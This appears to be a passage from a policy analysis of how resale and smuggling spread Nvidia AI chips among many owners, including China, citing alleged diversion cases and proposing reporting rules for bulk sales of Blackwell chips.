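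That alternative may improve in China. IFP expected Huawei to have nothing comparable to the H200 until late 2027, but ServerNews reports that Huawei has moved its Ascend 960DT training chip up to the first quarter of that year. Quantity is a bigger problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. As long as Huawei's output stays that far behind, a large stock of old Nvidia chips would remain valuable in China even after Huawei could make chips as good.

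### From a few large owners to many small ones

A young chip generation is easy to monitor because a few companies own most of it, but resale gradually spreads the chips among more owners. If hyperscalers hold 71% of the hypothetical 6 million H100e, five companies have about 4.3 million. If they later sell half of that in lots of 250 chips, they make about 8,500 sales. A government that could once have asked five companies for an inventory would then have to find thousands of owners, many of them abroad.

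Smaller lots limit what each owner can do. At a third of peak speed, 250 H100s would need about two years to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, compared with five weeks for the smuggled cluster of 5,000. The danger is that a buyer recombines the lots. Collecting 120,000 chips would take 480 purchases of 250, which would attract attention if one company made them all, but much less if they were spread across dozens of brokers.

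In China, many sellers offer restricted chips, and some buyers order them in bulk. Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024 that found more than 70 distributors, and a *New York Times* report a month later that found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. One dealer said that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Selling the chips is legal in China even where importing them breaks American law. Buyers could pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which made selling attractive to anyone who had the chips.

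Two cases account for about 90% of the H100e in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find servers holding only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. Courts have not settled either case, and the list favours schemes big enough for someone to notice. Even so, it suggests that a government gains more by watching a few large transfers than by pursuing hundreds of shops.

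These were mostly new chips, so they are only indirect evidence about how owners will dispose of old ones. Dealers sell used A100s, and *DumpsterCluster* describes a working system built from used V100s, but no public source measures the size of the second-hand trade. That trade also has fewer checkpoints than the trade in new chips. One Chinese broker's $120 million order for new chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, whereas the maker may not know about a sale between two private owners. If second-hand owners cannot use the maker's repair service, the maker also loses one of its few chances to see the chips again.

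Blackwell has not yet gone through this process. It may reach 41 million H100e by mid-2027, and two percent of that would be 820,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the AI compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. To track these chips, governments could require large owners to report bulk sales and the buyers' names. The rule would cost least and provide the most information if it began while a handful of companies still owned most Blackwell chips.
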